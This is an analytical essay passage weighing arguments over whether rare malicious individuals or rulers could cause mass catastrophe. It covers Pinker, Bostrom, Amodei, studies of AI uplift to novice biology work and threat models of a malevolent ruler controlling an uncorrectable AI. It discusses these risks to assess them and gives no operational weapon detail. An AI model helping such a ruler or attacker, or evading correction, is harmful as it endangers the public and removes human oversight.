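| succeed | 1 in 100 | 0.8 |
| end civilisation | 1 in 100 | 0.008 |

If these were the figures for one generation, malicious people would end civilisation about once in 125 generations.

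Each of Pinker's fractions is a share of the people left after the previous step, so multiplying them is correct whether or not malice and skill are correlated. The result depends on the two being independent only if the second fraction is the share of the whole population that has the skill. In that case, the final figure falls to 0.0008 if skill is ten times rarer among people who want to commit mass murder than in the whole population, and rises to 0.08 if it is ten times more common. Defenders of the argument can reasonably expect skill to be rarer, since a scientific career takes years of patience and cooperation.

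The fractions can also change together. A technology that made weapons easier to build would increase both the share of malicious people who could make one and the share whose plans succeeded. If each rose tenfold, the final figure would be 0.8 instead of 0.008. The small fractions are therefore not separate layers of protection, each of which would hold if another failed.

Nobody has measured even the first fraction in the chain. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, complains that researchers on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, had hardly discussed who would use the means of destruction if they had them. According to *Who shapes global risk*, Torres catalogued the kinds of agent who might do so in 2018, and called for more concern about people who express omnicidal beliefs. An omnicidal agent would kill all or nearly all of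 humanity if able to. A catalogue shows that the fraction is above zero, which Pinker never denied.

Even a small probability can also matter. If the end of civilisation meant the death of everyone, a probability of 0.008 would amount to 64 million expected deaths per generation, which most people would think worth some trouble to prevent. Part of Pinker's answer, in an essay adapted from the book, is that false alarms can themselves be catastrophic. He gives as examples the imaginary "missile gap" that set off a nuclear arms race and the fear of Iraqi weapons that led to the invasion of 2003. People also have limited attention, and he would rather they gave it to climate change and nuclear war than to exotic threats.

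He also argues that nobody can estimate the probability of such rare events. Whether someone says 0.01 or 0.00001, the number mainly reflects how confident that person feels. This seems right, but it also weakens his own argument, because without reliable estimates nobody can show that the product of his four fractions is too small to matter.

### Thick tails and safe records

Torres's later line-by-line response, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, points out that Pinker had taken extreme attacks more seriously in an earlier book, *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). There Pinker explained that deaths from terrorism follow a power law, which makes very large attacks unlikely but not astronomically unlikely. He wrote that a long conspiracy with a horrendous death toll was "within the realm of thinkable probabilities".

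Pinker explained the pattern by arguing that longer plots do exponentially more damage but have an exponentially smaller chance of success. Suppose each extra stage of planning makes an attack ten times as deadly but only a fifth as likely to succeed. The expected number of deaths then doubles with each stage, because 10 × 1/5 = 2, and most of the expected deaths come from the rarest attacks. If each stage instead cuts the chance of success to a twentieth, the expected deaths halve with each stage, and the rarest attacks contribute least. This is a power law, in which the chance of an attack that kills at least *D* people is proportional to *D* to the power of −α. α is about 0.7 in the first example and 1.3 in the second, and the rarest attacks account for most of the expected deaths when α is below 1.

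Whether brilliant malice is too rare to matter depends on whether, as attacks become deadlier, their probability falls faster than their death toll rises. We cannot tell from the record of past attacks. Pinker noted that the largest attacks are so few that they scatter around the expected line or fall below it. He concluded that the worst attacks are possible but their likelihood is unknown. Torres thinks this is enough to justify spending modest sums on studying them.

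The absence of any such catastrophe so far is good evidence against a high yearly risk, but only weak evidence against a lower one that would still matter. Suppose that people have had the means to destroy civilisation for 80 years and nobody has done it. If the yearly risk were 4 per cent, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about one in twenty-five. If it were 0.5 per cent, the chance would have been about two in three, but the risk of catastrophe over the next century would still be about 40 per cent. If the means have existed for only five years, even a yearly risk of 4 per cent would usually have produced no catastrophe yet.

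The record for natural dangers is far longer. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that humanity and similar species have lasted too long for the risk of extinction from natural causes to be above 0.1 per cent per century. But he notes that conditions have changed, since there are now more people and they live closer together. No comparable record exists for engineered diseases, and a new tool can make much of the existing record irrelevant.

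Torres adds that observers can never find the extinction of all observers in their own past, however likely it was. People who infer safety from humanity's survival may therefore underestimate the risk of extinction. But this point does not apply to attacks that kill thousands or even millions, because they leave plenty of witnesses. If brilliant malice were common, history should contain many such attacks by individuals and small groups, and it does not. Pinker has made a similar point about ordinary violence, arguing that every city would have bombings and sabotage every day if many people were eager for senseless destruction. The rarity of such attacks is probably the best evidence for the view, but it only shows that few people act on a wish to destroy. Fear of prison or death may restrain others who have that wish.

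Quiet years can lead people to underestimate a threat. Pinker wrote in 2011 that people no longer needed to worry about a nuclear world war. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the reasons for worry never went away after the Cold War, and that people just thought about them less between 1990 and 2014. He is writing about states, not lone killers, but the same caution applies to both. Pinker's later essay does call nuclear war a real threat that is nowhere near solved.

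Much of the wider quarrel between Torres and Pinker is about quotations and sources. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who introduced Pinker's reply in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), thought most of the alleged errors concerned these and the rest were differences of opinion. That may be a fair defence of the book, but it does not answer the points about thick tails and safe records.

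### Kelly's lone villain

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that a malicious genius would fail even if he existed. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay he posted on The Technium in 2012 and later updated, he proposes a "theorem" that a person working alone today can kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago.

Kelly begins with the film villain's secret base, full of machines that the villain invented and runs by himself. Kelly finds it hard enough to keep three computers and a network working. A new and complicated weapon would need many people to build, test and repair it. The more people a project needs, the more social resistance it meets, and the harder it becomes to find money and staff. A scientist who tried to make a deadly disease alone would also have to test it without killing himself or his family. He concludes that powerful technology is safer than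 it looks, because it takes cooperation and most people will not cooperate in mass murder.

Kelly asked weapons experts how many people one person could kill with a weapon used alone, and the answer was several hundred. He also looked through a long list of rampage killers on Wikipedia and reported that none had killed more than 100 people. For larger attacks, he divided the number of deaths by the number of people involved:

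| Case | Deaths | People involved | Deaths per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rampage killers | up to 100 | 1 | up to 100 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | about 3,000 | 19 hijackers | about 158 |
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 100,000 to 400,000 | 130,000 | about 1 to 3 |

Kelly puts the figure for the 2001 attacks at 150 at most, and notes that it would be much lower if it included al-Qaeda's leaders and supporters.

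These figures help correct the impression films give, but they are weak evidence for a theorem. In the earlier version of the essay on The Technium, Kelly admitted that he had not done proper research and asked readers for counterexamples. His limit of 100 for rampage killers is slightly too low, since a 2001 attack in Shijiazhuang, China, killed 108 people and officials blamed it on one man, though that toll still fits his broader claim of hundreds. More seriously, he gives no death tolls from 200 or 2,000 years ago, so his evidence suggests a limit for the present but does not show that the limit has stayed the same.

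The atomic bomb also fits his argument less well than the table suggests. The 130,000 people of the Manhattan Project had to invent the weapon and build the factories for it. After that, a crew of about a dozen could drop one, and nobody had to invent the weapon again to build more. Most of the workers did not know what they were making, so they had no reason to resist. A leader who divides up the work and keeps its purpose secret can get people to cooperate who might otherwise resist, at least for a while.

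The security writer Bruce Schneier takes the opposite view from Kelly. In *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), he argues that as guns, explosives and malicious software become more powerful, a single attacker or small group can cause more destruction than ever before. Both could be partly right, because Kelly counts past deaths while Schneier describes damage people could now do. Kelly would answer that if nobody has managed to use a capability in all this time, it is probably harder to use than it looks.

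In the updated essay, Kelly concedes that cheap superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of helpers a lone villain would otherwise need, but replies that society could use the same AI to detect and stop the villain. This assumes that defence keeps up with attack, which is less certain for a disease that can spread faster than anyone can make and distribute a vaccine. The concession also matters for the rest of his case, because if AI did the helpers' work, there would be no helpers who might refuse.

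### What ineffective terrorists want

In *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that killing is not the main aim of most terrorists, because if it were, they would be better at it. In a database of more than 19,000 terrorist incidents between 1968 and 2004, only 35 per cent injured anyone. Even the attacks of 11 September 2001, by far the deadliest, killed about as many people as 29 days of road accidents in the United States. Organisations with money, members and years to prepare often kill fewer people per attacker than individuals with no backing and almost no preparation.

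Gwern doubts that stupidity or fanaticism is the explanation, because either might explain why one group chose poor methods, but hardly why nearly all groups have done so for centuries. Gwern also doubts that terrorists want a spectacle, with the deaths as a means of publicity. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed only five people and still caused enormous fear, which suggests that terrorists could frighten people much more than they do. Gwern prefers a social explanation, in which people join such groups for company and excitement. They like plans that are fun to discuss, while an effective plan would often mean years of dull work away from their friends.

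Failure can come from lack of skill as well as lack of desire, which weakens the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how well it pursues it. Suppose one attacker in ten wants to kill as many people as possible, and attackers with other aims choose a very deadly method only 2 per cent of the time. If the would-be mass killers are competent and choose such a method 95 per cent of the time, an attack by a less deadly method is strong evidence about motive, and the chance that the attacker wanted mass death falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If they are incompetent and choose a very deadly method only 30 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 7 per cent.

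Few terrorists have both the wish to kill on a large scale and the competence to do it. For now, that is good news whether they mostly lack the wish or mostly lack the competence. The reason would matter, however, if new tools made up for a lack of competence. Such tools would make a great difference to people who wanted mass death but had been bad at causing it, and little difference to people who joined terrorist groups for companionship.

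Terrorist groups are also an odd sample for studying pure malice. They need recruits, money and sympathisers, and most have political demands that would make no sense if everyone were dead. A solitary person who wanted to kill everyone would have no reason to join one. We can therefore learn a lot about organised terrorists from Gwern's evidence, but rather little about the rare individuals who worry Torres.

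*Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* applies similar reasoning to engineered disease. Its author thinks that only a well-funded group could carry out such an attack, and asks why that group would not choose simpler violence with roughly the same result. This argument works for a group that wants to kill some people or frighten a government, but not for an omnicidal agent, because no simpler form of violence would kill everyone.

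### The bet between Rees and Pinker

In 2017 Pinker backed his view with a bet against the Cambridge astronomer Martin Rees. Rees had predicted that bioterror or "bioerror", a biological accident, would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. They bet through Long Bets, a website for public predictions, and the stake was $400, according to UnHerd.

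Bob Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* explains that Rees believed biological research had become so powerful and so widely practised that a catastrophe was inevitable. Pinker pointed to the record of bioterrorism, in which one successful attack had made 751 people ill without killing anyone and another had killed five. He added that few people are eager for senseless destruction and that plans tend to go wrong.

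Under the bet's terms, casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment as well as those who die, so Covid-19 almost certainly caused more than a million casualties within six months. The result therefore depends on where the virus came from. Rees wins if it escaped from a laboratory, and Pinker wins if it passed naturally from animals to people.

The deadline passed without a decision, and the winner was still an open question when Rees (2021) returned to the subject that June in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*. Matt Ridley, a science writer and a friend of both men, wrote in The Spectator that Rees would probably have to pay, though Ridley thought this would be the wrong result. Ridley also reported that Rees was wary of naming a culprit because doing so could worsen relations between the United States and China. The bet still appears to be unsettled.

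Neither result would be much evidence about malicious geniuses. Rees could win because of an accident. Even if the chance of a deliberate attack on that scale had been as high as 1 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 96 per cent chance of none in four years.

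## The view that rarity protects us only while mass harm needs skill

Someone can accept that malicious geniuses are very rare and still expect malice to cause a catastrophe. On this view, people have been safe because few have the ability to kill on a vast scale, and hardly any of those few want to. A technology that spread this ability widely would also give it to people who want to kill on that scale. The number of malicious people with ordinary ability would then matter much more than it does while they can only attack those around them.

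### Joy's extreme individuals

The computer scientist Bill Joy gave an influential early statement of the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons had tended to require large-scale work. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need none of this: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He also worried that their products, unlike bombs, could copy themselves, so a small effort could do enormous damage.

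Joy feared the empowerment of "extreme individuals". A letter bomb from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician, had badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy also remembered a novel in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a plague, and he remarked that we were lucky Kaczynski had studied mathematics instead of molecular biology. With the same hatred but different training, Kaczynski might have killed far more than three people.

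Joy was at least premature. He wrote that such abuses were already within the reach of individuals and small groups, but more than 26 years later nobody has carried out an attack of the kind he described. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when the danger will arrive, though it doesn't refute him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the argument into a joke about Moore's law, the rule that computer chips get more powerful at a steady rate. His "Moore's Law of Mad Science" is that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". A reader quotes it in a comment on Schneier's 2017 post.

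Nobody has measured such a decline, and destroying the world would presumably also take money, patience and practical skill. But the joke shows how quickly a slow decline adds up. On the usual scale, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ above 160, and one in 740 has an IQ above 145. At Yudkowsky's rate, the minimum IQ would fall from 160 to 145 in 22.5 years, and the number of people clever enough would grow about 43-fold.

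### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this worry into a general theory in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball, and that drawing it would almost certainly lead to devastation unless the world had much stronger policing or global government than it has now.

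Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and he writes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. People would have been no more wicked, but he expects that many cities would have been destroyed even if governments had responded well.

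Bostrom calls the people who would destroy those cities the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would behave in ways that destroy civilisation even at great loss to themselves. The group includes more than malicious people, because the possible motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. An apocalyptic residual could therefore exist even in a world with no purely malicious people.

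He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that some fraction will choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. But he offers no count to support this, and the size of the fraction is crucial. If it were one in a hundred billion, a world of eight billion people would probably contain no such person.

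The danger also depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people could build a small nuclear device in a year. If the same team could instead make something that killed billions, a single success would be enough to bring down civilisation, and he would expect that to happen within a few years. He considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

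### Amodei on ability and motive

Dario Amodei applies the argument to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published on 26 January 2026. He is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei's position gives him access to tests that outsiders cannot run, but also an interest in the conclusion, since warning that AI could make anyone an expert makes AI look more capable. But acting on the warning costs his company money. He reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models.

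Amodei agrees with much of what the sceptics say about rarity, and thinks ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality, a promising career and a lot to lose. Such a person would need to be driven to it by pure malice, intense grievance or instability. He names Kaczynski, the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins and the cult Aum Shinrikyo as exceptions, and says such cases become famous because they are so unusual.

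He worries that AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He is less concerned about isolated facts, many of which anyone can look up, than about patient help over weeks or months, like technical support guiding a customer through a computer repair. With such help, a disturbed loner who lacks the skill for mass murder could do what now takes an expert, and an expert who wanted to kill could do even more.

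Amodei says that this would "break the correlation between ability and motive". Strictly speaking, the correlation could stay the same, because a malicious person who rents an AI system does not himself become cleverer or more disciplined. But the harm he can do would depend less on his own ability.

He also explains why he worries about weak actors causing destruction but strong actors seizing power. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. Weak actors can cause destruction if it is much easier to cause than to prevent, and there are far more of them than strong actors.

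### How the number of able and malicious people changes

Some invented numbers show how much the required skill matters. Suppose there are 5 billion adults and one in a million of them, or 5,000 people, would kill as many people as possible if able to. If the act needs an ability that only one adult in 100,000 has, and malice and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 5,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.05. That means there is about a one in twenty chance that any such person exists. If a new tool lowers the requirement so that one adult in 100 is able, the expected number rises a thousandfold to 50, even though people are no more malicious than before.

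Suppose Amodei is right about the negative link, and people who want to kill are on average slightly less able than others. In the table below, their average is the equivalent of 7.5 IQ points lower, and ability follows the same bell curve as IQ.

| Share of adults able to do it | Malicious and able, no link | Malicious and able, negative link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | about 0.005 |
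| 1 in 100 | 50 | about 12 |
| 1 in 2 | 2,500 | about 1,500 |
| everyone | 5,000 | 5,000 |

When only one adult in 100,000 is able to carry out the act, a negative link makes the expected number of dangerous people about ten times smaller. When one in 100 is able, it makes the number only about four times smaller, and when everyone is able it makes no difference. Going from one in 100,000 to one in 100 therefore multiplies the number of dangerous people by about 2,500 with a negative link, compared with 1,000 without one. A negative link makes the world safer while the act needs rare skill, but it also makes the past a worse guide to what happens when the skill is no longer needed.

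These are numbers of people, not attacks. Each person still has to decide to act, avoid detection and succeed, so Pinker's chain of fractions applies here too. The main disagreement is whether the fraction of malicious people able to cause mass harm will stay small.

Reducing the number of malicious people also helps less when more people are able to cause mass harm. If the expected number of dangerous people is 0.05, halving the number of malicious people roughly halves the chance that any dangerous person exists. But Bostrom argues that once almost anyone can use a destructive technology, halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

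His reason is that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed lies between 1 and 10,000, and is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 1,000 and 10,000. If 10,000 people are willing and able, they are enough whatever the number is. Halving the group to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

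Bostrom makes an exception for the first few years of a new technology, when using it may still require special equipment and training. If only people in a certain kind of laboratory can use it, carefully screening applicants could reduce the risk considerably. Those years might also give others time to prepare better defences.

### Averages and extremes

Pinker's evidence that violence has declined does not rule out mass harm by a rare individual. Schneier accepts that people have on the whole become less violent, but he points out that Pinker is describing the average person with average technology, while the danger comes from the most extreme person with the most extreme technology.

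Both trends can occur together. Suppose that over fifty years the share of people willing to commit mass murder halves, while the number each could kill rises from 100 to 10,000. The average person is less violent and the murder rate may well have fallen, but expected deaths from mass murder have risen fiftyfold. Schneier describes Pinker's optimism as a bet that moral progress will outpace destructive power, and he is less optimistic himself.

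He adds that the more people who could destroy a group, the more likely one of them will. Since travel and communication have made the whole world one group, everyone's safety could depend on the least supervised person in the least supervised country. He doubts that strict surveillance would fully solve the problem, because no security is perfect.

Schneier thinks that the destructive power of individuals seems to be growing exponentially, but his post contains no measurements of it. The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. His complaint is fair, because although past attacks cannot reveal a capability that nobody has used yet, anyone who claims that such a capability is spreading should have other evidence.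 Researchers have started to look for such evidence about AI by testing what beginners can do with its help.

### What beginners can do with AI

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test in a physical laboratory, conducted in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but not AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

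The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions for five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance.

AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success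 slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI had no effect.

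Amodei writes that, by Anthropic's measurements, mid-2025 models may have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's pooled estimate is lower, and its range includes a doubling but not a tripling. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Amodei does not say in the essay which tasks Anthropic used.

The effect may have been small because laboratory work requires a practical knack that text cannot easily convey. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But bad advice also seems to have contributed. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Researchers at SecureBio and the RAND Corporation later read the participants' conversations and also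 found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This matters for predictions because better models could give fewer wrong answers, even if they could do little to improve people's manual skill.

Other features of the trial make its result hard to apply to a real attacker. A real attempt would have been harder, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and some of their tasks were easier than the real ones. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the subject outside working hours, and had only four hours of training in using the models. A determined person with more time and a newer model might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

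Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. In a study released in February 2026, Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks.

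Hindustan Times reports that on a test of how to troubleshoot virology experiments, experts averaged 22 per cent, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent by themselves. The beginners did only about half as well as the models alone, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or failed to recognise good answers. If so, part of the remaining difficulty is in using AI, and systems that need less guidance could help beginners more, even without knowing any more biology.

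*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps themselves, on three tasks that combined biology with software. Every agent outperformed the median expert on all three. But the tasks mostly tested computer work, and the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that success there carries over fully to a laboratory.

A newer test with beginners found no clear benefit. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with a rival, Kimi K3, in a small planning exercise about a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. That conclusion seems too strong because the sample was small and had one large outlier, and especially because nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable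 models, but no results from a large laboratory trial of 2026 models seem to be available yet.

Complete beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Amodei thinks that models without safeguards may soon guide someone with a degree in another science through the whole process. Not everyone would gain the ability, but in the example above, even raising the share of capable adults from one in 100,000 to one in 100 increased the expected number of dangerous people from 0.05 to 50.

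### Whether many difficult steps still protect people

Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that even if AI makes some steps of a biological attack easier, the overall odds of success remain extremely low. An attack requires many steps, and failure at any of them is enough to stop it. If there are seven steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 per cent.

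This is right for one person making one attempt. But if AI raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50 to 90 per cent, the overall chance would rise from about 0.8 to 4.6 per cent, which is still low, though nearly six times higher. If 50 people each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from about 32 to about 90 per cent. A person who can repeat a failed step also has better odds than multiplying the seven chances together would give. Olvera's argument is therefore much less reassuring if many people try.

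Governments can also make the steps harder again. Amodei noted in January 2026 that no federal rule required American DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. Homeland Security News Wire has since listed a report that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA. Such controls don't depend on how clever the customer is, so they could still work if AI made expertise common.

### Whether malicious people would use the means

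All these tests measure what people can do, and their participants were paid volunteers with no wish to harm anyone. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that the unskilled people who would gain most from AI may not choose to attack even if they could. They are often disturbed and unpredictable. A disease might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and does not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. The work could also take months, even with AI's help, and most disturbed people may lack the patience.

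Such attacks have been rare so far, which gives the objection some support. David Manheim, the founder of a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer for its article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer was that most people don't want to do it and are busy. According to the article, people who do want to commit terrorism seldom have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Gwern's suggestion that terrorists prefer exciting plans to dull ones also gives the objection some support.

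Amodei replies that this would be "very flimsy protection to rely on". The motives of disturbed people can change, and some attackers have already used AI, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists are often willing to spend a lot of time and effort, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did. Future weapons might also single out particular groups, which would remove one reason for avoiding them. Even if the motive to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, "it only has to materialize once".

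AI would make a lack of patience less of an obstacle, much as it would a lack of skill, because a tool that does more of the work requires less patience from its user. But a preference for guns is a matter of motive, which a better tool wouldn't directly change.

But killers' preferred methods can change without any new technology. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, apparently because murderers copied one another. He uses this to support the objection, since it suggests that killers do not simply choose the deadliest method. It also supports his reply, because a single notorious biological attack could inspire others. Bostrom makes a similar point about his hypothetical home-made bombs, which he expects would become far more tempting once somebody had used one.

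Amodei's claim that one attack is enough leaves open how soon it would happen. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but expects the risk to build up over a few years and millions of people. Suppose each of the 50 people in the earlier example has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting an attack and carrying it through. The chance of at least one success within ten years is then about 40 per cent. If impatience and a preference for other methods reduced each person's chance to one in a million per year, the ten-year chance would be about 0.05 per cent.

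## The view that malice matters most in people who hold power

A ruler who wants to kill a million people does not need to know how to make a weapon. He can give orders to an army, a police force and a civil service, whose members already have the skills. A malicious ruler can therefore cause a catastrophe without being a genius or waiting for a new technology.

Althaus and Baumann make the fullest case for this view in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020). They call people malevolent if they are very high in at least some of four dark traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. This category is wider than malice, since a narcissist who ruins other people to win admiration may be purely selfish. Of the four traits, only sadism clearly involves wanting someone to suffer. They accept that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence,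 irrationality and indifference, but they worry about malevolent people because a few have come to lead powerful states and more could.

### How malevolent people could gain power

Malevolent people may want power more than others, since narcissism and Machiavellianism often involve an obsession with power or fame. They may also be better at getting power, because anyone unwilling to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage in a revolution or a lawless state. Althaus and Baumann think malevolent people might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders.

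Even a modest advantage at each stage would make malevolent people more common among those who hold supreme power than among adults in general. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adult in 100 is malevolent, and that malevolent people are ten times as likely as others to seek supreme power and twice as likely to get it if they try. Malevolent people would then make up about 9 per cent of those who seek it and about 17 per cent of those who get it.

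Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts that the effect is large. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), he argues that most of the selection for such a position must be for competence. This is probably true, but the effect could still be large. Picking one person out of 140 million, roughly the population of Russia, means halving the population about 27 times. Making malevolent people 20 times as likely to be picked, as in the example, accounts for only four or five of those halvings. Most of the selection could therefore be for competence and luck even if one ruler in six were malevolent.

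Power may also make people more malevolent. If so, many rulers would be malevolent even if malevolent people had no advantage in gaining power, and keeping out people who are already malevolent would do less good.

### Diagnosing dictators from a distance

The historical case rests mainly on Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Althaus and Baumann cite historians and biographers who report that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and made their loved ones watch. Mao reportedly enjoyed watching torture and joined in imitating what the victims went through. Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and had their deaths filmed. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly.

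Some of these sources are more reliable than others. Speer spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler, and the story about Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many scholars of China consider one-sided. But the evidence of the three men's cruelty does not depend on any single anecdote, and a psychologist who had never met them could reasonably conclude that they had little concern for their victims. It is much harder to tell from such records whether a man lacked concern or wanted his victims to suffer.

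Hindsight is another difficulty, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. People who know that a leader killed millions tend to look for signs of a cruel personality and find them, while overlooking the same signs in a leader who did well. Hindsight also affects Althaus and Baumann's examples of autocrats who governed better and seemed kinder, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Kemal Atatürk of Turkey. Atatürk's government killed thousands of Kurds at Dersim in the late 1930s, and a historian who began with that event might describe his character differently.

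Even a correct diagnosis would not show that malevolence caused the deaths. Hitler could have enjoyed watching a few enemies hang and still have ordered the murder of millions for other reasons. Most of the deaths under Mao came in the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, when officials enforced a disastrous farm policy and were afraid to report bad harvests. Mao's cruelty made this worse, but it does not explain why he believed in the policy.

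### What advanced AI would change for a ruler

Dictators today need soldiers to obey them and workers to tax, so they have a selfish reason to keep much of the population alive and reasonably healthy. One reader of Habryka's essay points out that this reason would disappear if AI systems did all the work. Machines could also replace the soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order or join a coup.

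Death also limits what a dictator can do. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to replace the old gods with a single one, but the old religion returned soon after he died. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AI system and the technology to copy his mind onto a computer, which could let him rule forever. Even if he died, the AI system could keep pursuing his goals, with nobody able to change them.

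For this to happen, someone malicious would have to want to influence a powerful AI system and get enough control over it. The system would then have to become strong enough to overcome opposition, and people would have to be unable to correct it afterwards. A head of state meets the first two conditions more easily than a lone killer. He could put a national project under his command, or send spies or hackers to steal the leading system if it belonged to someone else.

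His malice could then shape the system's behaviour in several ways. Most directly, his engineers might succeed in making it do exactly what he wants. If he hated only a few enemies, a system that tried to infer the general principle behind his hatred might apply it to millions of people. Mistakes in specifying his goals would not necessarily prevent harm, because a wish for others' pain is simple enough to survive some mistakes. He might also build a system to defeat a rival's benevolent one, and give it the goal of destroying whatever the rival's system tried to protect.

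Malevolence could also cause an accident. Psychopathy is associated with extreme risk-taking, so Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent person in charge of an AI project to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions. The project might then produce a system that nobody controls.

### What a secure dictator would want

Much of what dictators do may have little to do with liking cruelty. Habryka bases this argument on *The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. A ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to pay them off, crush rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would prefer. Habryka doubts that Putin enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. If nobody could remove him, Putin would not need to do either.

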